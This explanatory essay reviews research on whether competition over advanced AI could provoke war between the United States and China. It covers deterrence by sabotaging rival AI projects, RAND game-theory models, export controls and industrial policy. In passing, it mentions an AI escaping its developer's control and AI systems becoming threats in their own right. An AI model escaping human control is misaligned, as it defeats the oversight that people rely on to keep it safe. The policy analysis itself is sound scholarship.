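*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fearon disagrees in his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University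 of Pennsylvania.

Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state conquer a rival that has well-protected nuclear weapons. To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to find every submarine, truck-mounted missile and hidden warhead at once, with no chance to rehearse. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country. North Korea has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. In the example above, a secure nuclear force would keep a state's strength from falling to 0.2, however few factories it had.

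He also expects a delay between an idea and its military use, because people still have to design production lines, build factories and train forces. AGI's most important military effect may therefore be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's. He thinks this will depend more on how well a government and society organise themselves than on who has the best AI. Even a vastly better arms industry would give a state little power over a nuclear-armed opponent, but it could still matter in a fight over territory that neither side would risk nuclear war for, or against an opponent without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan.

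In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects the gains from advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and he expects gains in manufactured goods to take years. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that a state with AGI would have to find uses for it that cost less than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail to find them.

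If they are right, the shift in industrial power would look more like the gradual one in the table than one sudden drop. Binder estimates that American electricity output would take four to five years to double for the first time after full automation. Satellites could also photograph the large construction sites of new robot factories, though converted car plants would be harder to spot. The shift would therefore be easier to observe than progress inside an AI laboratory, which should make it less dangerous by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning.

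But the lag also gives a rival years to see what is coming and try to stop it. In the example, waiting is safe because the declining state can fight later at only slightly worse odds. Waiting to sabotage an AI project might not be safe, because the project may be easiest to stop while it depends on a few data centres and much harder to stop once thousands of factories use the results. A rival that expects to lose its chance of sabotage faces something close to the sudden drop, even if production grows slowly.

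### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and now heads AI at Meta. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because it could lose its independence either to the rival or to an AI that escaped the rival's control. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

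The sabotage could start with covert tampering that spoils a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger exists whether or not anyone plans for it, and they want governments to make it more predictable by telling each other which activities would provoke an attack and how their responses would escalate. Governments would also let each other check data centre activity. The clearest trigger they propose is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

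The declining state in the example expects at most 1.8 from peace. Suppose it would lose 0.5 by sabotaging its rival's AI, and success would keep the two equal, leaving it half of the remaining prize, or 5. Sabotage is then worth trying if its chance of success is more than about 16 percent. If the rival would retaliate and do damage worth 2 whether or not the sabotage worked, the chance would have to exceed 78 percent. Much of the dispute over MAIM is about how well sabotage would work and how the victim would respond.

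*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy to damage. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting these projects would take money and time that a racing state would rather spend on research, so even a state that kept racing despite the threat of sabotage would progress more slowly.

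Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM gets Cold War deterrence backwards. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the standard response. Fearon's earlier theory offers a way to measure this danger. If a state would win 70 percent of the time by attacking first and 40 percent of the time after being attacked, no peace can hold unless the two sides' combined losses from war exceed the difference, 30 percent of the prize. Cyberattacks that work only by surprise would widen the difference. However, Fearon suggests in his 2025 paper that attackers may also lose confidence in their own systems, because the enemy may already have penetrated them.

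A threat of sabotage also needs a trigger that both sides recognise. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that progress in AI has no clear red line comparable to the launch of a nuclear missile. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, finds that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may be unable to tell how far a rival has got.

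Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They also say poor observation makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make sabotage safer. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack even when the rival is doing nothing.

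In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives rough odds for the three steps of the argument. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. Lowering or raising every estimate by ten points changes the result to 15 or 39 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, and he treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong retaliation.

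### RAND's models of the race

In a 2025 RAND paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five national security problems that AGI could cause:

- a state suddenly obtains decisive "wonder weapons"
- the balance of global power shifts
- non-experts become able to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems begin to act as threats in their own right
- relations between states become less stable

Fearon thinks the first two are too unlikely to justify an arms race or an attack, and worries more about terrorists and propaganda.

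In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China with game theory, starting from the prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other's AI and 2 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Whatever the other does, each country does better by sabotaging, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. Root also finds that both countries choose sabotage and end up worse off, and that wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes and even repeated play make this outcome worse. Repeated play often helps players cooperate, but Fearon's example of gunslingers suggests why it might not when one side could lose for good.

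In Root's last model, shared dangers such as misuse of AI may allow cooperation. If any sabotage in the invented game also created a danger that lowered both countries' payoffs by 1.5, a country would get 3 by leaving a restrained rival alone and only 2.5 by sabotaging it. Both would then hold back as long as each trusted the other to do the same. RAND has published a similar model in which each country weighs the benefit of getting AGI first against the risk of an accident, and the incentives favour speeding up. The results of such models depend on the payoffs they assume, and nobody has measured the real ones.

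Karl Mueller of RAND, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. The exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* supports him a little. Participants responding to a possible AGI breakthrough based their choices on how much advantage they thought the first country to develop AGI would gain, and this affected whether they would consider steps that made a crisis more dangerous. However, the participants were not national leaders, and their choices had no real consequences.

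In papers for Perry World House, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals have, so a quick and open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because companies and states in a hurry neglect safety and security. He wants countries to agree on standards and verify compliance, partly by accounting for how companies use large amounts of computing power. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a state that fears sabotage has good reason to avoid. Fearon's 1995 article describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Japan knew its army was better than Russia believed, but revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

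Other RAND researchers advise the United States to prepare to survive the race without trying to win it outright. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal promises between the United States and its rival not to attack each other's AI projects, although he accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. In a paper described in a RAND newsletter, Chase and Marcellino argue that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid an unwanted war, but would take deliberate diplomacy.

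Strategies like these would also make sabotage less tempting. If better protection of the AI industry cut an attack's chance of success from 50 percent to 10 percent, the state in the example would no longer gain by attacking, even if it expected no retaliation.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning with factories

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought have discussed whether an authoritarian state could reach AGI late and still end up with the largest industry. Such a state can hold down consumption, order companies to invest, and approve factories without long disputes. In 1942 the Soviet Union moved much of its output into arms, and its people had no say in the decision. China also starts with a larger industrial base than the United States.

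Suppose the United States automates manufacturing two years before China and doubles its output every 20 months, while China later doubles its output every 12 months because it reinvests more. If they start from their present shares of world manufacturing, 17 and 29 percent, American output would pass China's after about 15 months and be about a third larger by the end of the two years. China would be ahead again 13 months later. A two-year head start would therefore keep American output above China's for a little under two years, assuming that China, once it automated, had equally good AI and enough chips, energy and materials.

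Mueller suggests that China's leaders might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first and concentrate on stealing the results, expecting to put them to better use. China would then have little reason to attack American data centres.

Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) expects AI systems to cause frequent accidents, and argues that countries should subtract the damage when they count the benefits of AI. This argument does not depend on the type of government. For example, if one country starts using advanced AI two years early, gains 10 units of benefit a year and loses 4 to accidents, a more careful latecomer that also gains 10 but loses only 2 will match its total net benefit by the end of the first country's eighth year. Jackson borrows from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding the idea of a sprint to invent advanced AI, followed by a marathon to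 spread it through the economy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* also argues that American strategy concentrates too much on the sprint.

The main reply is that a country with a lead in AI can stop others from catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become a basis of economic power, and they want tighter export controls and better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Delaney notes that China might not keep up even with stolen American models, because it has less computing power. A robot workforce would need chips as well as models, so a chip shortage would limit how many robots China could use.

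Controls would still be a weak guarantee. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe security at most laboratories as lax, and cite an estimate by two of their critics that China is only months behind in AI. A narrower model may also be enough for factory work, as it was for the Neuromeka soldering robot, and weaker chips may be enough to run it. Controls probably work best against training the most powerful models and worst against copying a robot already on sale.

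The American government has relaxed its controls on selling AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are far more powerful than those it could sell to China before, to approved Chinese customers in return for the government receiving a quarter of the revenue. Companies wanted the sales, and some officials argued that China would otherwise build up its own chip makers.

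### What governments have done

China has tied its AI policy closely to industry. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which aim for more than 70 percent use of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other departments issued a manufacturing plan that calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan name AI-controlled robots as a future source of growth, and separately call for faster development of uncrewed and "intelligent" combat forces.

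CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A government that cares most about using AI in factories has less reason to fear an American laboratory breakthrough, but would seem more threatening to American planners who worry about missile production.

American policy has put more weight on the most advanced models and the data centres that run them, but it also covers industry. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for federal support for new manufacturing technology, a review of supply problems in robot and drone manufacturing, and faster adoption of AI in the armed forces. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission, with advanced manufacturing and critical materials among its priorities. None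 of these documents promises a fully automated arms industry, and a government's published targets do not establish what its factories will produce.

Both governments are thus supporting civilian technology that could also make weapons. In their paper for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this makes ordinary arms control a poor fit for AI, because civilian and military systems are often identical, and inspections that could tell them apart would reveal each side's commercial and military secrets. Robot factories would present the same difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires military AI to be visibly different, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. A government might accept that for its drones, but a machine that can make both car parts and missile parts would be harder to mark.

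CNAS advises Washington to prepare for several outcomes at once. It recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
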